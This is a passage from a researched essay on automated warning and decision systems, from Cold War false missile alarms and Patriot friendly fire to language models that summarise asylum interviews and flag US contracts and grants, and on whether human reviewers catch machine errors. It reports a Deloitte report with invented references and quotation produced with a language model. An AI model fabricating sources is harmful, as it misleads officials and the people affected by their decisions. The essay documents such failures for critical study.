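The next false alarms came from a part of the system that did no analysis. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a filler message to check that the lines were open. It had the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In the early summer of 1980, a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) describes what happened on 3 June.

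| Minutes after the first false count | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 missiles, and soon 200 |
| Under 2 | Strategic Air Command orders bomber crews to start their engines |
| 6 | Its screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles |
| Soon after | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 missiles that have already landed |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
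| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Hart and Goldwater found that officers at all the posts had concluded within minutes that the data were false. They reached this conclusion because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and each post was receiving different data. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so it showed no missiles and NORAD's staff could not see what they were sending to everyone else.

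The crews started their engines anyway. Strategic Air Command took that step even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because bombers on the ground would not survive an attack and the engines could be switched off again. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference sets off protective steps, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was coming.

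Senior officials could hear of an attack before they heard of any doubts about it. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken at three in the morning by a call from his military assistant, who said that about 250 missiles were coming. A second call put the number at 2,200. By Brzezinski's account, he was a minute from phoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive placed these calls in November 1979, but Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour of the June alarm much better.

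NORAD then ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings recurred on 6 June. Strategic Air Command again ordered its crews to start their engines, and took 17 minutes to end the alert. NORAD later removed the missile count from the filler message and gave its staff a display of what they were transmitting. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data before alerting crews.

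Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to launching a nuclear war, although GAO (1985), the congressional audit office, later told Congress that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators were probably right about those nights, because many steps remained between starting engines and dropping a bomb. But the political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, points out that the same fault could have coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, when officers would have been more likely to believe the warning. Brown also worried about the opposite error, and told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead people to ignore a real one.

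### Petrov and the Soviet satellites

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet computers indicated that the United States had launched a missile from Montana, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the satellite warning centre near Moscow, had to say whether the attack was real. He told the BBC (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013) that the program had rated the alert's reliability as "highest". He called the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction.

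Petrov had less information than the Americans. Other operators told him they had registered no missiles, and Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) adds that the ground radars showed nothing. But the empty radar screens were weak evidence that there was no attack. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) puts the warning time at about 15 minutes from radar and perhaps 30 from satellites, so the screens would also have been empty for about the first 15 minutes of a real attack. Petrov had ten minutes to decide, according to Russia Matters.

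Petrov therefore had to judge whether the alert made sense. He had learned to expect a massive American attack, and he reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles. He also found it suspicious that the alert had passed 28 or 29 checks so easily. He normally worked on the warning software, and the satellites had gone into service before they were fully ready. An officer who knew only the instructions would have had less reason to distrust the system's "highest" reliability rating. Even so, Petrov put the odds that the alert was false at 50-50, and he was sure only when 23 minutes had passed without an explosion.

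His reasoning was good, but it could have been wrong. A small first strike, perhaps aimed at the Soviet leadership, would have looked much like what he saw.

The likely cause was sunlight. Forden and colleagues calculated that the satellite, the missile field and the sun were in line at that moment, so high clouds could have reflected sunlight into the sensors. They call this explanation a guess, but the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite with a different viewing angle the following year.

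Much of the story rests on Petrov's memory. His former commander, Yuri Votintsev, made the incident public in the early 1990s, so a second witness confirms that it happened. But the ten minutes of doubt, the reasons for disbelief and the claim that a colleague would have raised the alarm all come from interviews Petrov gave years later. Accounts also differ on how the alerts were handled. The BBC writes that he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, while Russia Matters says the alerts went to the General Staff automatically. It is also doubtful that his report alone prevented a war, because several command centres stood above his and Soviet plans at the time relied mainly on retaliating after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

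### Why one alarm proves so little

Nuclear attack has an extremely low base rate. Hart and Goldwater report that between January 1979 and June 1980, American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four led to a threat assessment conference. None of them concerned a real attack, so the false discovery rate was 100 per cent.

Some invented figures show how much a second sensor helps. Suppose an attack comes on one day in 100,000. A satellite system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days it will give about one true alarm and 100 false ones, so an alarm means roughly a 1 per cent chance of attack. If an equally good radar, which fails for unrelated reasons, also reports missiles, the chance rises to about 91 per cent. If the radar should have detected missiles by now but has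 not, the chance falls to about one in 10,000.

One warning source can confirm another only if the two can't share a fault. In June 1980, screens at several command posts showed missiles, but every false count had passed through the same equipment at NORAD, where a chip had failed. The screens together were therefore only one piece of evidence.

### Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft

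Patriot is an American air defence system that classifies the objects on its radar and can fire missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. These modes are close to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people.

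Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the Patriot crew thought they were firing in self-defence. A British inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide, that the criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. The crew had trained on generic threats and not learned to spot false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

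After that, commanders kept their launchers on standby to allow a second look before Patriot fired. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years as a psychologist working on air defence to explain why this precaution failed. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries under the battalion's command were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no missile to intercept, the interceptor homed in on the F-18.

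The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably stopped every one. But the board found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. This way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were only nine enemy missiles among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

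Two of the eleven engagements were wrong, a false discovery rate of 18 per cent, which the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The false positive rate across all friendly flights was about one in 20,000.

Patriot crews lacked most of what had protected the officers of 1979 and 1980. They also had less chance to reverse a mistake, because a launched missile is much harder to take back than an order to start engines. The Defense Science Board found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that a battery could be "very much alone", with weak links even to its own headquarters. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years training mainly on ballistic missiles, and their skill at tracking aircraft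 had faded.

The board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley doubts that this is enough, because people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in within seconds. He thinks a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, whatever the rules require. He had warned the Army about this in 1992. The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer who had given the order before the F-18 was hit, because the officer had not stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

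More human control can also make a defence too slow. After the second incident, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get that permission. Hawley writes that the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that luckily there were no more missiles to shoot at.

### Forecasts with months to spare

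Governments and aid agencies also use computers to warn of wars and displacement weeks or months ahead. The US military's research agency, DARPA, began the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) in 2007. Its software converted millions of news stories into coded records of who did what to whom, such as a government threatening a rebel group. Statistical models combined these records with facts about each country to forecast rebellion, insurgency, ethnic or religious violence, and domestic or international crises. The first version covered 29 countries in Asia and the Pacific.

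ViEWS is a forecasting system run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, who publish its results each month. They train it on records of past fighting and on data about population, economies and political institutions. It originally estimated the probability of deadly violence and now also forecasts the number of deaths, for whole countries and for map squares about 55 kilometres wide, up to three years ahead.

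The UN refugee agency's Jetson was built for a narrower task, predicting how many displaced people would arrive in each region of Somalia the following month. It used data on violence, rainfall, rivers and market prices, including the price of goats. Displaced people had told the agency that families sold their goats before a long journey the animals would not survive, so a falling price could mean that people were preparing to leave.

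High accuracy is easy to achieve in this field and often means little, because most countries stay at war or at peace from one month to the next. If 30 of 170 countries are at war, and next month two of those wars end and two begin elsewhere, a forecaster who repeats this month's list will be right about 166 countries, or nearly 98 per cent, but will miss both new wars. A useful test therefore compares a model with that simple forecast and measures separately how well it does in places that have been at peace. Violence is rarest in those places, so a model sensitive enough to catch new wars will raise many false alarms.

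### When a correct forecast changes nothing

An officer at Strategic Air Command had a standing order for what to do when missiles appeared on the screen, but most people who receive a conflict forecast have no such order. If Jetson predicts that 5,000 people will reach a district next month, an aid agency knows where to send tents. But a foreign minister can't tell from a 20 per cent chance of civil war within a year whether to send a mediator, cut off arms sales or move embassy staff out.

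Acting on a forecast of war may be sensible but hard to defend. Suppose mediation costs 10 million euros and prevents half the wars it is used against, each of which would cost 500 million. With a 20 per cent chance of war, the expected saving is 50 million, five times the cost. But four times out of five there would have been no war anyway, and critics can say the minister wasted the money. If mediation does prevent a war, the forecast still looks like a false alarm. A minister who waits until war breaks out can at least point to it as the reason for acting.

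Donors behaved similarly before the 2011 famine in Somalia. Forecasters had warned of a severe food crisis from the second half of 2010, but large sums arrived only after the United Nations declared a famine in July 2011. About a quarter of a million people died. For a drought, a trigger can help to reduce this delay because donors can agree on a level of rainfall. Governments would find it much harder to agree in advance on what to do about a neighbour whose risk of civil war passes 20 per cent.

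## Language models that summarise, draft and sort for officials

A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that can summarise, draft, classify and answer questions. It produces finished prose that could pass for a colleague's work, whereas a conflict forecast reaches a minister as a number. Governments use these models to shorten interview records, sort contracts and write reports. An official who reads a summary bases decisions partly on what it contains, even though governments usually describe the models as aids that leave every decision to a person.

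### What a summary leaves out

Suppose Samira applies for asylum and her interview runs to 50 pages. On page 12 she says that the police arrested her at a demonstration and let her go after two days. On page 38 she mentions that her uncle bribed an officer to release her. A summary contains no false statements and includes the arrest and the release, but it leaves out the bribe. A human caseworker concludes that the police had lost interest in her and refuses the claim.

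In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, the program did part of the analysis and left the selection to the caseworker. A legal opinion on Britain's asylum tools, quoted by the immigration law service EIN, makes the similar point that the tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" rather than simply organising what is already there. A human assistant would leave things out too, so the important questions are how often each omits something important and whether anybody checks.

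### Asylum interviews in Britain

Britain's Home Office uses one tool to summarise asylum interviews and another to search and summarise its policy notes on claimants' home countries. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of both tools in 2024.

The summary pilot ran for two eight-week periods in two offices, which the department chose because they were available. In the first period 60 caseworkers had summaries and 15 did not, and in the second the numbers were 45 and 15. Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32 per cent, which implies they took about 49 minutes instead of 72. In a separate pilot, the policy search tool saved 37 minutes a case. The caseworkers logged these times themselves.

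Technical specialists read every summary before any caseworker saw it, and withdrew 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. Reviewers then checked a sample of decisions and found that their quality was about the same with or without the tool. That is reassuring about summaries a specialist has approved, but the pilot could not show how the withdrawn ones would have affected decisions, because no caseworker saw them. The 23-minute figure also leaves out the specialists' time. Critics often cite the finding that 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries, but only 26 people answered the survey, so this was about six people.

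All asylum caseworkers got the summary tool in April 2026, without a specialist reading every summary first. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by Open Rights Group, a campaign group that wants both tools suspended, draws on ministers' letters and freedom-of-information replies. It found that specialists had checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries generated between April and July, and that the error rate was higher than in the pilot. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that 45 of the 203 summaries the department checked (22 per cent) had failed.

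If those 203 summaries are the 0.3 per cent, the tool produced roughly 70,000 in those months, and about 15,000 of them were faulty if the failure rate was the same throughout. The estimate is rough because the checkers may not have picked summaries at random. The Home Office has not published its marking form, so a failure could mean a wrong date or a missing account of torture.

The department's main defence is that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide, as a minister told parliament in a reply published in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that caseworkers don't have to check the summary against the transcript. Both statements can be true. A caseworker who reads the whole transcript carefully will probably find the bribe on page 38, but then the 23 minutes saved are harder to explain. Some of the saving probably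 comes from the summary reminding caseworkers of the basis of a claim, as users said. Some may come from caseworkers reading the transcript less closely, which the published evaluation did not measure.

Britain's borders inspector may look into the Home Office's OpenAI-based asylum tools next year. The inspector had already found the effectiveness and reliability of one of them to be "varied", and the Home Office has promised updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

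### Contracts, grants and visas in the United States

In February 2025 President Trump gave US agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with the cost-cutting team DOGE, wrote a script to do this for the Department of Veterans Affairs. He finished the first version on his second day. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and the contracts it flagged.

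The script sent the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, to an older OpenAI model. On the first pass, the model extracted details such as the contract's value. On the second, it judged whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel. It based this judgement mainly on whether the contract directly supported patient care.

The first pass valued about 1,100 contracts at 34 million dollars each, though some were worth as little as 35,000 dollars and the correct figures were in a public database. The second pass required judging what a hospital needs, but the model had only the opening pages of each contract and almost no information about how the VA works. It marked internet service as munchable because it was too far removed from patient care. For a contract to maintain the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, it returned "not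 found" in every field and still marked the contract as munchable.

The prompt, the written instructions to the model, included corrections for past errors. ProPublica found that all of these corrections dealt with cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. ICE had similarly revised its detention tool to match more closely what its officers already preferred.

The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia said he would never recommend that anyone simply follow his code's output, and that no contract ended without human review. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled by June 2025, including one to maintain a gene sequencer used in cancer research.

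In September 2026 the VA's inspector general published a review of the contracts the department had ended after DOGE's requests. The VA had terminated 435 of the 2,210 contract actions examined, and had reinstated or never terminated the rest (Mordowanec, 2026, *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*). The terminated actions were worth about $1.1 billion, while the department had at first reported $120.9 billion (Oliverio, 2026, *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*). Some staff had only hours to do hundreds of reviews, though the terminations generally met the legal requirements (Heckman, 2026, *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*). These totals can't show how many cancellations began with the script, but they suggest that officials turned down many proposed cuts even when rushed.

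At the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds scholars and writers, two DOGE staff members put short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT. They asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion, and requested an answer in under 120 characters (Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*). The endowment then cancelled more than 1,400 grants, according to ACLS, a scholarly federation that sued. One of the staff members later testified that he had never defined DEI for ChatGPT and did not know how it interpreted the term, according to Techdirt's *Court To DOGE Bros*.

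In May 2026 a federal judge ruled the cancellations of humanities grants unlawful and permanently blocked them (Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*). The court found that DOGE officials themselves had "exercised decisive authority" over which of the endowment's grants to end (SDNY Blog). At the VA, Lavingia had at least passed his list to staff, some of whom knew the contracts.

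Much less is public about the use of AI to revoke student visas. In March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the State Department was using AI to search student visa holders' social media for apparent support for Hamas. Later that month the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said he might have revoked more than 300 visas. The department did not explain at the time how the tool worked or how often it was wrong, so outsiders could not tell how many revocations began with a flag from the tool. The task is hard because a program has to distinguish a student who praises Hamas from one who quotes it or criticises Israel.

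In a separate operation that spring, immigration officials ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through a criminal-records database and then cancelled thousands of student records. People sometimes confuse the two operations, but this one used record matching, as in Robodebt and MiDAS, and needed no language model.

### Drafting a report and sorting a consultation

In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte charged the Australian government about 440,000 dollars for a report on the computer system that penalises jobseekers for missing appointments or failing to meet other requirements. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from the judge in Deanna Amato's Robodebt case. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a language model and repaid part of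 its fee. The department said that the substance and recommendations had not changed, which is an odd defence because it implies that the false references had never supported the conclusions.

Britain's government has had better results with Consult, a tool it built to sort responses to public consultations. For each question, a model proposes a list of themes, officials edit the list, and the model then assigns each response to one or more themes. Its first live use, in 2025, covered more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and the government reported that the results nearly matched those of officials. Later that year Consult sorted about 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in around two hours for 240 pounds, and experts then spent 22 hours checking its work.

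Language models are well suited to sorting consultation responses because a mistake usually does little harm. A misplaced response changes a count by one, while leaving a fact out of a summary can decide an asylum claim. Officials can also re-sort a sample by hand and measure how often their results differ from the model's. They still have to look for unusual responses, because an objection that only three people raise may be correct but never become a theme.

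Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tested a model on a task that needs more judgement. A large Canadian child welfare agency worried that it was keeping some families under supervision for too long. The researchers used the model to find passages in caseworkers' notes about the goals each family had agreed to, and compared its labels with their own. The model could help show when a case was progressing or drifting. But it failed to detect patterns that take social work training to interpret, and caseworkers most wanted help with those.

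### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, a virtual assistant that had been answering questions on the government's website. Rama said Diella would take over decisions on public tenders and make the tenders free of corruption. A program that chose the winners by itself would be at level 10 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

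A year later, the government was still planning to bring AI into procurement. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, hoped to do so by autumn of the following year, according to the state Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. According to an October 2026 headline from Abc News, *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, it would start within the autumn. Either way, Diella would have held the title for about a year or more before the government used AI in procurement.

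Diella's visible work has been closer to a spokesperson's. By mid-November 2026 it had presented a new model of centralised purchasing in a video message (24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*), and Rama had announced a second assistant called Gjoni (24 ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*). Britain's asylum summariser probably affects more decisions than Diella does, although it has no official title and the Home Office insists that it makes no decisions itself.

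Even if Diella worked, it would depend on the people who write the tender conditions and maintain the software. Prosecutors are investigating the agency that developed Diella over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

### Pilots at the United Nations

Most of the UN's uses are more modest. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report on the Operational Use of AI in the UN System* (2024) describes uses ranging from translation to predictions for humanitarian work. It warns that agencies working separately may build the same thing twice. Several of the tools it describes are chatbots that search an organisation's documents and pass the relevant passages to a language model, which writes the answer. A user can check the answer if the chatbot shows which passages it used.

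Falling budgets are one reason for UN agencies' interest in AI. Smith (2026) reports in *UN agencies embrace AI as budgets fall and staff demand rises* that the UN had more than 700 AI pilot projects in 2024–25. Sameer Chauhan, who directs the UN's shared computing centre, said that "very few" were completed or achieved what people had expected. Agencies have used AI to create avatars that give their leaders' speeches in several languages, and the World Food Programme works with a service that finds people's records from their photographs. A wrong match is more serious than a bad avatar because it could delay somebody's food.

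The number of pilots is therefore a poor measure of how much judgement the UN has handed over. Khuloud Odeh of the UN's telecommunications agency expects staff to experiment with these tools even without official support, so managers may also be unaware of some of what has been handed over.

### How easily people can see the errors

Whether errors made by language models are harder to find than those of older systems depends on the kind of error and on who has the evidence.

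| Tool | Typical error | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Income in the wrong fortnight | Payslips |
| Amsterdam's fraud score | More wrong flags for one group | Results from many investigations |
| VA contract script | Wrong contract value | A public database |
| Deloitte's report | Invented reference | A library catalogue |
| Asylum summary | Missing fact | The full transcript |

People can check a language model's instructions without reading code, because they are in ordinary language. When Lavingia published his prompt, procurement experts could see that it never defined the terms it relied on. The Home Office, however, refuses to publish the prompt for its summaries. The VA model wrote a reason for each answer, and ProPublica learned from these why it had marked internet service. Such reasons are also generated text and may not reflect how the model reached its answers,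 but reviewers can dispute them. The Dutch officials who checked childcare claims saw only a high score, with no reason for it.

Robodebt's mistake was easier to challenge than a summariser's because it was the same for everyone. Once Amato had shown that averaging could not prove a debt, the argument applied to hundreds of thousands of people. A summariser can omit a bribe from one transcript and a date from another, so proving one mistake does little for the next claimant. Its output can also vary when it runs twice on the same transcript.

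Caseworkers could check a summary more quickly if each sentence cited a page of the transcript. The Home Office's designers left these references out of the pilot to keep it simple, and some caseworkers said this was why the tool saved them little time. But references can't help anyone spot a fact the summary left out, so somebody still has to read the original. Watchdogs are under pressure to save time too. The VA's inspector general uses Microsoft's Copilot to review interview transcripts and other evidence from its inspections of health facilities, according to Graham (2026), in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*.

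The claimant would be the best person to check a summary of an asylum interview. Samira would have noticed at once that the bribe was missing from hers. Claimants can correct the interview record, as Illingworth points out, but the Home Office doesn't tell them that a model has summarised it, and they never see the summary.

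## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Human approval makes decisions more accurate only if reviewers can tell good output from bad. Reviewers can err by accepting output that is wrong (automation bias) or rejecting output that is right (algorithm aversion). Britain's Home Office defends its automated asylum summaries by pointing out that a caseworker still makes every decision, and governments have defended bail scores, fraud models and care assessments in much the same way. Researchers have now tested many times whether reviewers can tell when the output is wrong.

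### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green of the University of Michigan collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them by what they demand (*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, 2021).

| Demand | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | EU data protection law |
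| Preserve human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a person makes the final decision in high-impact cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

An agency can get round a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having somebody click a button. Rules that preserve officials' discretion rely on them to override the tool well, and Green cites evidence that they usually don't. Police in London who used live facial recognition, for example, judged its matches correct at three times the true rate. None of the documents that call for "meaningful" input defines the term, though they suggest that reviewers should be free to disagree with the tool, should understand it and should weigh all the other information. Green objects that judges are already free to disagree, that explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and that training reduces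 automation bias but doesn't remove it.

Green also thinks it makes little sense to ask staff to catch a tool's errors. An agency buys a tool because it predicts better than its staff, then asks them to spot the tool's bad predictions, which is harder than making a prediction themselves. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that if a score may not change any sentence, there is no reason to use it.

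His most serious charge is that oversight rules make bad tools look safe and shift the blame to junior staff. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, but blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The officers could have investigated properly, but they hadn't chosen the system.

Green proposes that agencies justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in a decision before they use one. Some uses would be banned however accurate the tool was. The more discretion a decision needs, and the less trustworthy the tool, the smaller the tool's part should be. If an agency plans to rely on human reviewers, it would have to show by experiment that they can do the job. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, already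 does for surveillance technology.

This puts the burden of proof on the agency, which chose the tool. But where the evidence is poor, Green would by default leave the decision to people, who don't have to pass any test. Amsterdam discovered its caseworkers' bias only because it was trying to replace them.

### Advice that fits a prejudice

Besides automation bias, people sometimes accept bad advice because of selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it confirms what they already believe. In experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. The researchers then varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance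 when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. Reviewers who follow advice selectively in this way may correct the machine's mistakes about some groups but not others, which an agency won't notice if it looks only at the overall override rate.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger test with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers in a timed task or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

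About a third of the professionals had no tool. Another third had a "fair" tool that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a tool that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of tool they had, and warned those whose tool used gender and nationality that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not change how closely the professionals followed the tool's advice. Without a tool, they favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair tool, and with the discriminatory tool they favoured men. The fair tool did not remove bias by nationality. The professionals' own preferences about applicants affected their choices as much with a tool as without one.

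Although participants often ignored the tools, the discriminatory one still changed whom they favoured. Even when a tool graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following either tool.

The payment scheme may explain part of this. Participants were paid for picking good performers, and the discriminatory models were more accurate in the researchers' checks, at a little over 91 per cent compared with 84.5 per cent for the fair ones. A public official with a legal duty to treat people equally has a different incentive. But professionals in follow-up interviews and workshops said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, so employers' incentives may have a similar effect outside the laboratory. The research centre's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded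 that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

### Whether people and machines do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, they expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.23.

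Much depended on who was better to begin with. Where people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
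| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Out of 100 hotel reviews, the AI alone got 27 wrong and people working with it got 31 wrong, so people introduced four more errors than they corrected. When the task was identifying birds, errors fell from 27 to 10, so people must have corrected at least 17. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so an agency can't tell from its tool's accuracy alone whether human review will help. It also needs to know how accurate its staff are without the tool. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

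These results support Green where a tool does outperform the staff. But average accuracy counts every error equally. A reviewer who wrongly delays four small payments and stops one wrongful deportation lowers average accuracy but may still be worth employing.

The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find the studies, read them and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) and worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (by 0.35). The second figure is less reliable than the size of the collection suggests, because only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone and the researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage.

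Explanations had no significant effect in the 2024 analysis, but in the later studies covered by the newer analysis, people gained more from AI that explained its output. That gain is measured against people working alone, so it doesn't show that the explanations helped anyone catch the AI's mistakes.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Some reviewers don't have time to check decisions properly. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) lists a shortage of time, context or skills among the reasons people rubber-stamp a computer's decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased reliance on automated advice. If managers allow ten minutes for a check that takes 30, they have decided that most files will not be checked properly.

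Other reviewers have time but nothing to check the output against, like the Michigan investigators who had only an averaged wage figure. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a public register's entry for Avola, a tool that supports caseworkers' decisions. The entry stresses that the caseworker has the final say. The study calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", because a caseworker may not understand what influenced the result and may assume it is objective.

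Showing reviewers the machine's reasons may not be enough for them to catch its errors. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the discriminatory tool influenced professionals even though they could see how much each characteristic had added to an applicant's grade. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes another experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after they were told how the algorithm worked and had used it repeatedly.

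*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking the work of AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps. People given a long log of these steps missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. This could do harm in a busy office, because managers who see reviewers working faster and more confidently may well give them more files.

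Fear of blame also discourages overrides. Kentucky's judges became more lenient when they could put part of the blame on a recommendation, and other officials may follow a computer for the same reason. But De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which making people accountable reduced automation bias. Both effects are plausible, depending on what people have to answer for. If a supervisor asks for a written reason only when a caseworker departs from the score, agreeing is the safe choice. Pokharel and colleagues similarly count managers' scrutiny among the drawbacks of overriding. Agreeing is less safe if the supervisor also picks out some cases where the caseworker agreed and asks why.

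Finally, reviewers struggle to stay alert when errors are rare. If a tool is wrong in one file out of 200, a caseworker who reads 40 files a day will meet about one error a week, after some 199 checks that found nothing. Hawley saw the same problem in Patriot crews, but there is less direct evidence of it from welfare offices. It also can't fully explain why reviewers miss errors, since the police in London and Detroit trusted systems that were often wrong.

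### Reviewers who know something the machine doesn't

Corrêa (2025), reviewing the literature in *Better together*, reports that defenders of human oversight claim, among other things, that it can reduce bias and error and makes a named person accountable. On the evidence so far, accountability is a poor argument for oversight if the named person can't change the outcome. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

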